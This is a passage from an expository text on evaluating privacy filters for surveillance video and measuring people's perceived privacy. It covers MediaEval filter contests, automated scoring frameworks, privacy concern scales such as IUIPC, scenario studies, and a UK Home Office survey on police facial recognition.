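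*Multi-Level Cartooning for Context-Aware Privacy Protection in Visual Sensor Networks* (Erdélyi, Winkler and Rinner, 2014) took the opposite approach to the Berlin team, using a filter that makes the whole picture look like a cartoon and pixelates the faces. The filter scored above the median for intelligibility and pleasantness in all three groups, and slightly below it for privacy. On a computer small enough to fit inside a camera, it processed only one full-HD frame every five seconds, which is too slow for a guard watching live.

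The contest was easier than real surveillance because the organisers had marked every face and body by hand and labelled the thefts and fights. The filters did not have to find anyone, and the Berlin silhouette could turn red at the right moment because a person had already labelled the crime. With an automatic detector, some frames would go unprotected, as happened in the clip that spoiled the scores in the 2012 study.

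The 2015 task moved to drone footage of a car park, with people loitering, fighting and stealing a car. According to Badii, Korshunov and colleagues (2015), in *Overview of the MediaEval 2015 Drone Protect Task*, the plan was for 6 security practitioners and 11 untrained viewers to answer 13 questions about three clips from each team. The final ranking would depend on the weight given to each criterion, which the competing teams would agree among themselves. A team whose filter looked pleasant but protected privacy poorly would therefore have had reason to push for more weight on pleasantness.

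### Scores between 0 and 1

In *Privacy Protection vs. Utility in Visual Data*, Erdélyi, Winkler and Rinner tried to reach similar judgments without human viewers. Their framework runs ordinary computer vision software on protected video and uses formulas called evaluator functions to convert each result into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

For privacy, the function measures how often a recogniser fails to identify people:

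identification score = 1 − (correct recognitions / all appearances)

They calculate it in three ways. Suppose a woman appears in 100 frames, and the recogniser names her correctly in three of them.

- With single frames, each frame counts separately, so the score is 0.97.
- With aggregated frames, one success counts for every frame, as under Saini's worst-frame rule. The score is 0.
- With fused frames, software first combines several pictures of her into new ones, which may show more than any original does. Again, one success counts for all her appearances.

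For utility, they measure the share of faces or bodies that a detector still finds and the share that tracking software still follows correctly. They also measure detection on aggregated and fused frames, but only after giving the detector extra training on the protected video. This favours the filters on both utility and privacy, because the recognisers get no such training and cannot adapt as the detector does.

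When Erdélyi and colleagues applied the framework to the eight filters from 2014, seven scored 0 for privacy with aggregated frames. One of the seven paints the background over each face, leaving no face to recognise, but it scored only 0.52 with single frames and 0.14 with fused ones.

Chance explains a good part of this. The clips showed only ten people, and the recognisers always returned a match. Random guesses would be right about one time in ten, so with 766 usable faces, or about 77 per person, almost everybody would be identified correctly at least once. The researchers also counted the best of three recognisers in each frame, which gives the attacker three guesses. An aggregated score of 0 therefore does not show that a filter leaks anything. The framework would need to compare scores with chance, or use recognisers that can return no match.

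Surprisingly, two of the eight filters made people easier for the software to find than in the unprotected video. Tracking scores were nearly equal for all eight. A comparison of pixel values gave every filter a score between 0.99 and 1, too narrow a range to distinguish them.

### How far the framework agreed with viewers

Erdélyi and colleagues averaged their three privacy scores for each filter and compared the result with the average from the three groups of viewers. The table ranks the filters from 1 (least private) to 8 (most private).

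| Filter | Rank by viewers | Rank by framework |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of colour | 1 | 1 |
| Blur and pixelation | 2 | 2 |
| Blur, fewer colours and circles over faces | 3 | 3 |
| Cartoon effect | 4 | 4 |
| Faces painted out | 5 | 7 |
| Distorted bodies and drawn faces (Lausanne) | 6 | 6 |
| Scrambled pixels | 7 | 8 |
| Coloured silhouettes (Berlin) | 8 | 5 |

The correlation between the scores was 0.563 for all eight filters. It rose to 0.95 without the Berlin filter. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, which compare only the rankings, were 0.850 and 0.764 for all eight filters.

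Erdélyi and colleagues explain the Berlin result by noting that their software examined only faces, while viewers look at the whole body, which the silhouette hides. That is a good explanation, but it is also a reason to keep the silhouette filter in the calculation, because it shows that a test limited to faces can undervalue the filter people find most private. The two methods agreed completely about the four weakest filters but disagreed about three of the four strongest, which a careful buyer would be choosing between.

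The human and software measures of utility were not correlated. The viewers had answered questions about what was happening in the clip, whereas the software had looked for faces and bodies, and a program can find a body even when no one can tell what the person is doing.

### What counts as useful

Because usefulness depends on the task, recent studies report several measures of it. *Generative Video Anonymization* tests whether a detector still finds the people in the protected video, whether their joints are in the same places as in the original, and whether an action-recognition program gives similar results for both. It excludes the people when measuring changes to the picture, because a score that rewards similarity to the original person would penalise a filter for changing how that person looks. The table gives some of the results for 50 clips.

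| Protection | People still detected | Agreement about the action | Rank-1 rate of a body recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Blur | 81.3% | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Solid grey fill | 8.1% | 44.8% | 6.1% |
| DeepPrivacy2 (whole body) | 93.4% | 61.1% | 33.1% |
| Sun and colleagues' program | 91.9% | 77.6% | 63.8% |

DeepPrivacy2 keeps slightly more people detectable, but Sun and colleagues' program preserves people's actions much better. One reason is that DeepPrivacy2 treats every frame separately, so the artificial person flickers. Sun and colleagues' program also leaks far more in this test, with a rank-1 rate of 63.8%, compared with 1.4% in the developers' own test, which used a different recogniser and different footage.

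The usefulness of protected video also depends on the software that analyses it. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2025), in *Unmasking Performance Gaps*, protected a large collection of surveillance videos of robberies, assaults and other incidents in four ways, then ran four programs that look for abnormal events. The score in the table is the probability that a program rates a random abnormal moment as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%.

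| Detection program | Unprotected | Blur | Black mask | Encrypted pixels | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 80.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% | 81.2% | 79.5% |
| UR-DMU | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 81.4% | 84.8% |
| BN-WVAD | 83.6% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| PEL4VAD | 85.2% | 84.7% | 84.5% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

Encrypting each person's pixels worked best of the protections with MGFN and worst with the other three programs. Most of the differences are small, which suggests that these programs can find trouble without seeing what people look like.

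A useless system can still score well. With black masks, BN-WVAD scored higher than on unprotected video, but its false alarm rate rose from 48% to 99.65%. The score reflects only how the program ranks moments, not whether it raises alarms at the right ones, so a guard would need both figures.

### Counting people or spotting theft

In a made-up example, a shop wants to protect the privacy of people filmed at its entrance, where 1,000 people pass and 10 of them steal something. Filter A replaces each person with a plain upright figure, and filter B blurs people but leaves their arm movements visible. Assume that an attacker can identify equally few people under either filter.

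| | Clear video | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | 990 | 980 | 900 |
| Thefts spotted | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Utility for counting | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Utility for spotting theft | 1 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Each utility score is the result on protected video divided by the result on clear video. Filter A is better for counting because separate upright figures are easy to count, while blurred people walking close together merge into one. Filter B is better for spotting theft because a guard has to see a hand go into a bag.

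If the shop wants both and weights the two scores equally, filter B averages 0.90 and filter A 0.66. Filter A scores higher only if counting gets more than about 87% of the weight, so whoever sets the weights largely decides which filter ranks first.

The scores also don't distinguish losses that can be corrected from those that can't. If filter B always misses about 9% of people, the shop can correct the count by dividing it by 0.91, but it cannot recover the six thefts that filter A hides. If the shop only wants a count, it could store the number and delete the video, which would protect customers better than either filter.

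The assumption of equal leakage is unlikely to hold in practice, because the arm movements that reveal a theft also help identify a person by the way they move.

### The privacy-utility curve

Most filters have a strength setting, so comparing two of them at one setting each may only show which developer chose the stronger setting. In *SEBA*, which presents software for testing face and gait anonymisation, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) recommend testing each filter at many settings. They plot privacy, which rises as recognition accuracy falls, on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis. The area under the resulting curve combines the two in a single score, with a larger area being better. A filter with only one setting gets the area of the rectangle between its point and the origin, so a privacy of 0.5 and a utility of 0.95 give a score of 0.475.

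The trial run used 100 people from a collection of celebrity photographs, chosen because they were easy to tell apart. The attacker trained on anonymised faces, and in a second version of the test tried to restore the original face first. Utility was a face detector's average confidence, counted as 0 for any picture in which it found no face.

DeepPrivacy's artificial faces had almost the same utility as clear photographs. Strong blurring and wide bars over the eyes protected privacy better, reducing recognition to below 40% and in some cases below 30%, but had much lower utility. Without the restoration step, all recognition rates were far above the 1% expected by chance.

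Blurring did better than the eye bar when the attacker worked on the anonymised faces directly, but worse when the attacker restored the faces first. Todt and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the area for both attacks and using the lower figure.

The area is convenient for a first comparison, but it averages over settings that an operator may never use. Suppose two filters have these invented results:

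| Privacy | Utility of filter C | Utility of filter D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Filter C scores better than filter D on the area between the first and last settings, at 0.39 compared with about 0.32. But filter D is the better choice for an operator who needs a privacy of 0.8, because it keeps four times as much utility at that level. The area also grows with the range of settings tested, so areas are comparable only if every filter covers the same range.

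The measure of utility needs as much care as the area. A high confidence score from a face detector shows that a picture contains something that looks like a face, which is enough for counting faces. DeepPrivacy would get the same high score if the shop wanted to spot theft, although the score contains no information about anyone's hands.

### What viewers notice and what they miss

Human viewers are the right judges of a filter when the threat is a person watching a monitor. Their answers can show that an outline reveals someone's sex, or that a blur leaves a guard confident in a wrong answer, which a recognition rate would not show. Viewers also see the whole scene, which is why they correctly rated the Berlin filter as hiding more than the face.

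The viewers in the studies by Korshunov and colleagues only had to describe strangers, not name them, so they are a fair substitute for a new guard but not for a neighbour who knows the people filmed. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity*, Lander, Bruce and Hill asked people to identify famous faces in short television clips. They still recognised some faces through the pixelation or blur, and recognised moving faces better than still ones, so a test with photographs may overstate how well a filter protects people on video.

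*Masking the identities of celebrities* (2017) found that masking worked about equally well for celebrities and for people the viewers knew personally, and that even the strongest masking did not fully prevent viewers from recognizing faces. Covering the face more thoroughly may not help much, because viewers may then rely more on other cues, such as hairstyle and clothes. *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* tested this idea.

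Testers who cannot recruit people who already know the subjects, such as neighbours, can teach viewers the faces first. Orsten-Hooge, Baragchizadeh and colleagues (2019) compared eight ways of masking drivers' faces, using human viewers and a neural network, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Automated Identity Masking (AIM) Methods with Human Perception*. In the journal version, *Evaluating Automated Face Identity-Masking Methods with Human Perception*, the viewers studied high-resolution images of the drivers beforehand.

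Viewers cannot judge how much information remains in a protected video beyond what they notice. In tests reported in *Generative Video Anonymization*, a recogniser matched blurred people at a rank-1 rate of 78.7%, compared with 2% for random guessing among 50 clips. Viewers also cannot tell whether someone could undo a filter. *Privacy Blur* reports that ordinary implementations of Gaussian blur, the standard kind, are reversible enough to break privacy.

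The 2012 study assumed a guard who watches live video that nobody records, and its viewers saw each clip once. Their ratings are good evidence for that situation. But if an operator records the video, someone can pause it, enlarge it, or analyze it with newer software, and the ratings no longer set an upper bound on what that person could learn.

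## Questionnaires and scenarios for perceived privacy

To find out how exposed people on camera feel, researchers have to ask them, because viewers who rate a filter judge how well it hides somebody else. Researchers can use a privacy concern scale, which scores each person on a fixed set of general statements, or a scenario study, which describes particular uses of a camera and scores each use.

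### Turning answers into a score

A single question measures concern poorly, because an odd word or a moment's inattention can change the answer. A scale therefore combines several statements, or items, about the same feeling, such as "It usually bothers me when online companies ask me for personal information." The respondent rates each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is usually the average rating.

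Averaging makes sense only if the items reflect the same feeling. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together and attributes each group to one underlying quantity, called a factor. An item's loading shows how closely its answers follow the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in those answers that the factor explains.

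Reliability is how consistently a scale measures whatever it measures. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The statement about online companies belongs to the Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns scale, or IUIPC, which Groß (2021), in *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC)*, tested on UK residents. The extended version (2020) gives the correlations:

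- The four items on data collection have an average correlation of 0.71, so α = 2.84 / 3.13 = 0.91.
- The three items on control have an average correlation of 0.36, so α = 1.08 / 1.72 = 0.63.

Many researchers accept any alpha above 0.70. Groß points out that Nunnally, whom they cite for this figure, accepted it only to "save time and energy" and wanted 0.80 for basic research. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Six control items that correlated no more strongly than these three would have an alpha of 0.77.

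A high alpha does not make a scale valid. People who agree with every statement answer consistently and get a high concern score whether or not they are concerned.

Another check is to ask the same people twice. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) asked people with visual impairments how comfortable they were with cameras in various situations, first in a survey and later in an interview. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87, which suggests that such ratings are fairly stable.

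### Westin's three questions

Alan Westin, a pioneer of privacy research, ran more than thirty surveys between 1978 and 2004. His best-known index is based on whether people agree with three statements: consumers have lost control over how companies use their information, most businesses handle it properly, and existing laws protect people reasonably well. According to the course slides *Privacy Perceptions* (Kafalı, 2017), a "fundamentalist" agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the other two, an "unconcerned" person does the reverse, and everybody else is a "pragmatist".

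Of the eight possible combinations of agreeing or disagreeing with three statements, six make someone a pragmatist. People who answered at random would be classified as pragmatists 75% of the time. The name suggests someone who weighs the benefits of sharing data against the risks, but none of the statements is about that trade-off.

The categories also predict little. Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues, in *The Westin Categories, Behavioral Intentions, and Consequences*, surveyed 884 people and found no correlation between a person's category and either what they intended to do or how they responded to the consequences. *Measuring Privacy* suggests that this is because the index leaves out context. People's judgements of specific situations are much more nuanced than three categories allow. This matters for policy because Westin's categories have supported the idea that notice and choice are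 enough to protect people.

### Concern for Information Privacy and IUIPC

The Concern for Information Privacy scale, by Smith and colleagues, has 15 items about how organisations handle data. In 2004, Malhotra, Kim and Agarwal adapted many of them for the scale in *Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC)*. They based it on social contract theory, which holds that people consider data collection fair if they have some control over it and know what it is for. They tested it by interviewing 742 people at home. The table applies the factors of both scales to a station camera.

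| Factor | Scale | What a worried commuter might have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Both | The camera records everyone who walks in |
| Unauthorised secondary use | Concern for Information Privacy | Footage for security ends up in a marketing study |
| Improper access | Concern for Information Privacy | An employee looks up a former partner |
| Errors | Concern for Information Privacy | A false alert leads to a stop |
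| Control | IUIPC | There is no way to refuse |
| Awareness | IUIPC | The sign does not mention face recognition |

The two scales seem to cover more together than either does alone. IUIPC has no item on errors, although a false alert is one of the worst harms face recognition can cause an innocent passer-by.

### Two weak items

Groß's main sample was 379 people, with another 433 to confirm the results. The analysis supported Malhotra's three factors, but two of the ten items fitted badly. The control factor explained only 17% of the variation in answers to one of its items, and the awareness factor explained only 20% for one of its items, both below Groß's criterion of 50%.

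Both items ask about two things at once. The control item has respondents rate the claim that companies invade online privacy when "control is lost or unwillingly reduced as a result of a marketing transaction", and they may agree with only half of it. An earlier researcher had dropped the same two items after a study of 353 people.

Without them, alpha rises to 0.72 for control and 0.76 for awareness, even though each of these factors has only two items. Groß recommends this shorter version, IUIPC-8. However, it covers less of both concepts, and two items are a weak basis for measuring a factor.

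Groß also objects to wording that both versions share. The full questionnaire uses the word "privacy" four times, which may prompt people to worry about it, and every item expresses concern, so anyone inclined to agree gets a high score. Few people would disagree that companies should disclose how they use data, and in the main sample the average for awareness was 6.5 out of 7. A score above the midpoint of 4 therefore doesn't show that a group is especially concerned. To show that, a researcher needs to compare the group with another that answered the same items.

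Scales with similar names do not necessarily measure the same thing. Groß mentions another scale of online privacy concern whose correlation with IUIPC was 0.25, so the two share only about 6% of their variation.

### When nobody chose the camera

Researchers use IUIPC in studies of cameras. For example, Alqarni, Timko and Rahman (2023) used IUIPC-8, alongside questions about trust and acceptance, in a study of facial recognition in Saudi Arabia. The scale is good enough for describing how privacy-minded a sample is in general, but it has several problems as a measure of how people feel about a camera.

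The questionnaire items assume a transaction in which a company asks for information online and the customer can refuse, give a false name or shop elsewhere. Surveillance cameras record people who haven't been asked, and a commuter who objects may have no other way to get to work. If she gives a low answer to an item about being bothered when companies ask for information, we learn little about how she feels when she is recorded without being asked.

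These questionnaires are also about companies. A person may trust shops and fear the police, or the other way round, and the police have the power to arrest her while shops do not. Being watched also differs from filling in a web form, because a stranger may look at her body and she may change her behavior in case someone is looking.

The most serious problem with using IUIPC to evaluate protections is that it measures a lasting trait. Groß notes that words such as "usually" make the scale unlikely to respond to short-term changes. If an operator gave passengers IUIPC before and after it started blurring faces, their scores would probably hardly change, even if they all felt much better about the cameras, because their opinion of online companies would be the same.

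### Scales for being watched

Some newer scales come closer to measuring perceived surveillance. *The validation of the Perceived Surveillance Scale* (2022) reports testing a scale in two surveys, of 137 and 1,008 people, and an experiment with 527. The scale focuses on personalised advertising and similar uses of data, so it measures whether people feel that companies are tracking them, and cameras are at most a small part of that.

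Lefkeli (2022), in *Being observed in the digital era*, developed a ten-item scale for the feeling that someone is seeing, recording or tracking one's actions, whether or not they really are. The reasons given for developing it include surveillance cameras and face recognition. All ten items form one factor. People who are self-conscious or anxious about technology score higher, so scores partly reflect the person as well as the surveillance. To measure a camera's effect, an operator would have to compare the same people, or randomly chosen groups, with and without the camera.

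In *Surveillance as a Socio-Technical System* (2025), 358 university students answered a questionnaire about how watched they felt under video surveillance and whether they censored or regulated their own behaviour. Students are used to cameras on campus and are unlikely to represent, for example, people whom the police often stop.

People can also be unconcerned about cameras for reasons unrelated to privacy. Conrey and Haney's *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance* examines fear of crime and authoritarianism as influences on attitudes. A questionnaire therefore has to ask separately whether people feel exposed and whether they approve of the cameras. None of these scales is yet a standard for cameras in the way IUIPC is for websites.

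### Scenarios and contextual integrity

A scenario study replaces the general statement with a short description of a situation. In a typical template, shown in slides published by the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, the respondent imagines being at work in a building whose cameras record video. The operator shares the video with law enforcement to improve public safety and will not delete it. Researchers vary the place, device, recipient, purpose and retention time between versions. In the study the slides describe, 1,007 people in the United States each rated 14 versions, saying how comfortable they were and whether they would allow the collection.

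Because chance decides which version each person sees, a difference in the average ratings can be put down to the detail that changed. Suppose a study varies only purpose and retention, and gets these invented average comfort ratings from 1 to 5:

| Purpose | Deleted at once | Kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Counting passengers | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Targeting advertisements | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The effect of deletion is the average of its two differences, (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 points. The effect of purpose is (2.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.8 points. Deletion matters three times as much for counting (0.6) as for advertising (0.2), perhaps because people who dislike the purpose don't much care how long the data is kept. Real studies have many more combinations and estimate the effects with a regression.

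The details that researchers vary come largely from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, information flows respect privacy when they fit the norms of the setting. Each flow has five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information is passed on. For example, a patient expects a hospital to show her scan to a specialist, but the hospital breaks a norm if it sends the same scan to her employer.

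The theory suits cameras well because it applies whether or not a place is public. Anyone in the station may see a commuter's face, but she can still object if the operator sends a picture of it to her health insurer. The theory works less well for new technology, where norms may not have settled. Scenario ratings then measure people's current comfort, which is evidence about norms but could change as they get used to a practice.

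### Ten days in Pittsburgh

People who imagine a scenario at a desk may not react as they would on the spot. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, followed 123 people in Pittsburgh for ten days in 2019. An app tracked their location. When participants visited a place such as a shop or library, the app described a plausible way cameras there might analyse video. They had to answer two questions about the details correctly before rating how surprised and how comfortable they were. They also said whether they would want a notification and whether they would allow the practice. In the evening they explained their answers.

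The study collected 2,328 responses covering 16 purposes. Ordinary surveillance without any analysis bothered people least, and they would have allowed it in close to 70% of responses. They would have allowed software that judged employees' productivity in barely 20%.

Zhang and colleagues also report this contrast as an odds ratio from a regression. The odds of refusing (refusals per acceptance) were 23.5 times higher for productivity than for ordinary surveillance. They describe participants as 23.5 times more likely to refuse, which is easy to misread, because refusals rose from about 30% to about 80%, less than a threefold increase. The odds ratio is so large partly because odds grow quickly at high percentages, and partly because the regression allows for some people refusing more than others.

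Predicting people's health raised the odds of refusal 29-fold, and using faces instead of identity cards raised them 5.5-fold. Refusals for detecting petty crime and for counting people anonymously did not differ significantly from those for ordinary surveillance. People refused more often in libraries and restaurants than in large public places such as stadiums, and less often at bus stops and stations. Purpose also matters to shoppers, who accept face recognition more readily for catching shoplifters than for loyalty schemes or advertising, according to DefSec's *In your face*.

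Two results suggest that technical privacy protections may not make people more comfortable. Participants refused about as often when an advertising system kept people anonymous as when it identified them. If anything, they refused more often when the system chose advertisements by age or race without identifying anyone, and some interviewees saw that as profiling. Retention time had no significant effect on refusals either, although with 123 participants the study could have missed a modest one. Shorter storage might therefore protect passengers better without changing how they feel.

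The four ratings also measured different things. Comfort with a practice correlated with allowing it (0.60), but wanting to be notified about it barely did (0.05). Many people would accept ordinary surveillance and still want to be told about it.

Taking part in the study changed some opinions. Participants refused more often as the days passed, and 60% said the study had made them more aware of what cameras could do. Of those who had wanted a notification every time, 44% later settled for fewer, and one wrote of having become "desensitized to the practice". A survey that asks people only once may therefore record a first reaction that a week of thought would change. *Facial Recognition*, by Zhang, Feng and Sadeh, analyses the written and spoken answers in more depth, but those answers come from the same 123 people, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

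The participants were mostly young, and 72% had a university degree. They also knew the scenarios were hypothetical, so they gave up nothing by refusing.

### What people think a protection does

Perceived privacy depends on what people believe about the system, and those beliefs often come from the operator. In *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles studied this for differential privacy, the method of adding noise to published results. They surveyed 2,424 people in the United States about sharing either their salary with a pay transparency project or their medical records with a research charity.

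The first survey asked which possible leaks people would want to know more about before deciding. Whether differential privacy prevents these leaks depends on where the noise is added. In the local version, each person's device adds noise before sending the data. In the central version, the organisation collects the exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes.

| Who or what might reveal the information | People who wanted to know more | Local version prevents it | Central version prevents it |
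|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation that receives the data | 60.3% | Yes | No |
| The organisation that collects it | 55.3% | Yes | No |
| A hacker | 52.1% | Yes | No |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | Yes | No |
| Published graphs | 40.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Police with a court order | 39.8% | Yes | No |

The central version reliably prevents only leaks through graphs, which were among people's least common worries. Among people who worried about hackers, those told there was no risk of a hack had three times the odds of sharing of those told the risk was high. Reassuring people about graphs had no significant effect.

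For the second survey, the researchers collected 76 real descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academics, and condensed them into six. Each participant saw one of the six or none. One description, in which people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset", multiplied the odds of believing that a hacker could not learn the information by 2.6, and the odds of believing the same about the police by 1.9. Both beliefs are right for the local version of differential privacy but wrong for the central one, and none of the six descriptions specified the version.

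Privid, which answers questions about video with added noise, is a central system because the operator keeps the original footage. A sign that described it in those words would make many passengers feel safer from hackers and the police than they are. British Transport Police's statement about immediate deletion could similarly mislead a commuter who doesn't know about the stored video. An operator could check whether a notice misleads people by asking those who have read it whether an employee, a hacker or a detective could still get a picture of them. It could then report the share of correct answers next to the comfort rating. If a notice raises comfort and lowers the share of correct answers, it has misled people.

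None of the descriptions significantly increased willingness to share. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the descriptions seldom addressed the particular leak each reader cared about. That is plausible, but the study may also have been too small to detect an effect. Only about 170 people read each description, and for the one that did best, the data were consistent with anything from a slight decrease in the odds of sharing to more than a doubling. An earlier experiment did find an increase, but it used longer explanations and excluded anyone who still misunderstood them, so it shows what differential privacy might do for people who understand it.

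### The privacy paradox

People who say they care about privacy often give away their data for very little. Researchers call this gap between concern and behaviour the privacy paradox, and some conclude that stated concern means nothing.

One reply is that poor scales hide a real link. Random error in two measurements weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

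If the true correlation between concern and behaviour is 0.50, a concern score with a reliability of 0.63 and a behaviour measure with a reliability of 0.70 would show a correlation of only 0.33. Groß offers unreliable scales as an alternative explanation of the paradox on these grounds. They can only be part of the explanation, because unreliability weakens an observed correlation without removing it. Raising the reliability of the concern score to 0.72, as IUIPC-8 does for control, would raise the observed correlation to about 0.35.

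A stronger reply is that the studies compare a general attitude with a specific act. On Nissenbaum's theory, a woman can consistently object to companies collecting data and give her doctor her medical history. Some of Cummings and colleagues' respondents were willing to share their records despite a risk they cared about, because they believed in the research. Attitudes and behavior can match much more closely when both questions concern the same situation. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between comfort with a practice and allowing it, though both measures were questionnaire answers rather than actions.

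People also cannot act on what they don't know about. Many of the uses in the Pittsburgh study surprised participants, and the more surprised they were, the less comfortable they tended to be.

For cameras, the privacy paradox hardly arises in its usual form, because behaviour is such weak evidence of what people want. Someone who enters a station with face recognition may approve of it, may have missed the sign, or may need to catch a train, so an operator has no basis for treating her entry as consent. Vignettes are no substitute for observing behaviour, and researchers disagree about how closely they match it. Cummings and colleagues cite evidence that they approximate real decisions well, while Zhang and colleagues consider imagined situations a serious limitation. A fairer test would need two entrances, one with a clearly marked camera and one without a camera but a minute further away,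 and would record how many people take the longer route.

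## Measuring public trust: surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries

Studies that use scales and scenarios often rely on a few hundred students or city dwellers with degrees. A police force that wants to claim public support for its cameras has to question people who resemble the public, and to ask about trust separately from approval of a particular use. Researchers can ask thousands of people the same short questions in a survey, or let a few dozen people talk for hours in focus groups and citizens' juries.

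### How the Home Office chose its sample

The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, surveyed people in England and Wales in January 2025 and published the results as *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The sampling was careful:

1. The researchers started from a panel of 22,029 people who had joined after an invitation to their home address. They kept the 19,314 who were still active, aged 16 or over and living in England or Wales.
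2. They invited 9,676 of these at random, balancing the draw by ethnicity, gender, age and region. They invited extra people from ethnic minorities and from South Wales, whose police force is a leading user of the technology.
3. About 40% of those invited completed the online questionnaire and passed the quality checks, which left 3,920 people.
4. The researchers weighted the answers so that the mix of ages, genders and regions matched official population figures.

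Weighting reduced Londoners' share of the sample from 20.1% to 15.1%, giving each Londoner an average weight of about 0.75. It raised the share of people aged 16 to 24 from 10.8% to 15.2%. Unequal weights make a sample less precise. The Home Office calculates that its 3,920 respondents give the same precision as a simple random sample of 2,706, so the margin of error on a figure of 64% is about 1.8 percentage points. For the 207 Black respondents, the margin is closer to 8 points, so small differences between ethnic groups are unreliable.

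The margin of error does not account for bias from people ignoring the invitation. Weighting corrects for age, gender and region but not for attitudes, and people who distrust the police may be less willing to answer a government survey about the police. The published figures allow a rough check. About 31% of respondents did not trust the police very much or at all, and around 42% of them supported police use of facial recognition, compared with 73% of those who did trust the police. If the distrustful group had been only half as likely to answer, its true share of the population would be about 47%, and overall support would be about 58% instead of 64%. Support stays above half even under this fairly extreme assumption, so a majority of adults probably did support police use at the time.

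### What counts as acceptance

On the general question, 64% of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Only 14% of respondents supported it strongly. The survey then described four uses and asked how acceptable each one was.

| Police use | Always or usually acceptable | Sometimes acceptable | Never acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a suspect's picture with police images after a crime | 81% | 16% | 1% |
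| Scanning passers-by for vulnerable people | 65% | 26% | 5% |
| Scanning passers-by for suspects | 59% | 29% | 8% |
| Photographing someone in the street to check who they are | 50% | 34% | 11% |

Acceptance of live scanning for suspects is 59% or 88%, depending on whether "sometimes" counts as acceptance. The Home Office's summary uses the higher figure. The questionnaire script, *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, offers three accepting answers and one refusing answer. Someone who would allow live scanning only after a terrorist attack has to tick "sometimes" and is counted in the 88%. Acceptance across the four uses of facial recognition spans 31 points if only "always" and "usually" count, but 13 points if "sometimes" counts too.

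The street check was the least accepted, even though it involves one person whom an officer already has grounds to stop, while a van scans everyone who walks by. Perhaps people find it easier to picture themselves being stopped than being scanned. Either way, acceptance does not simply fall as more people are scanned.

Only 25% of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about facial recognition in policing, and 11% had never heard of it. Many respondents knew little about it beyond the few sentences in the scenario. The scenario about suspects describes a successful search, in which the software finds a potential match and an officer reviews it and approaches the person. It does not mention false alerts, the number of people scanned for each arrest, or how long the police keep the video. Giving half the sample an extra sentence on errors would have shown how much that information affects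 people's answers.

Most of the 306 people who called live scanning for suspects "never acceptable" made exceptions when asked which crimes might justify it. Of these, 54% ticked murder, 52% ticked terrorism, and only 30% stuck to their answer for every crime. The Home Office takes this to mean that opponents still see value in the technology for severe crimes. This is a reasonable reading, but asking people to select all that apply from a list of twelve crimes also encourages them to select something.

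The most common concern on the list, at 68%, was that the technology "could be misused or hacked". Misuse is usually the work of an insider and hacking the work of an outsider, so a police force cannot tell from this figure whether to invest in watching its staff or securing its servers. That would require a separate survey with questions about each kind of attacker.

### Crime levels, places and trust in the police

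People were much more willing to accept live scanning in areas with a lot of crime.

| Area | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low levels of crime | 14% | 22% | 45% | 15% |
| High levels of crime | 45% | 34% | 15% | 3% |

The share who found it always or usually acceptable rose from 36% to 79%. Both areas appeared in the same grid, so every respondent saw the contrast, which may have encouraged them to answer differently for each. Asking half the sample about one area and half about the other would probably have produced a smaller gap. Respondents also had to decide what counts as a high level of crime, and many were presumably thinking of places where they do not live. The cameras would scan the residents of those places most often, but the published results do not separate their answers from everyone else's.

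Acceptance also varied by location. It was 81% for airports, 70% for train and bus stations, 64% for protests and 44% for hospitals, and lowest for residential streets, at 37%. Stations were therefore a comparatively easy place for British Transport Police to start a pilot.

Support also followed trust in the police closely:

| How much the respondent trusts the police | Supports police use of facial recognition |
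|---|---|
| Completely | 81% |
| Somewhat | 72% |
| Not very much | 46% |
| Not at all | 30% |

Even among people who did not trust the police at all, only 39% opposed the technology, and about 31% were neutral or unsure. The Home Office warns that differences between groups do not show what causes an attitude. Trust may make people accept the cameras, or a general worry about crime may make them favour both the police and the cameras.

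The trust question came at the start of the questionnaire and listed the police alongside seven other institutions, such as the NHS and the press. It measures general confidence in the police, which is broader than confidence that they will handle face data responsibly. Asking it first makes sense because a discussion of cameras could influence the answers about trust. But people who have just said that they distrust the police may feel some pressure to answer consistently when asked about the cameras.

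### Who would avoid a scanned place

The survey also asked whether people would still enter a public area if they knew police were using live facial recognition there. It would make no difference to 67%, and 8% would be more willing to go in. Another 17% would consider avoiding the area or spend less time there, and 4% would avoid it completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away.

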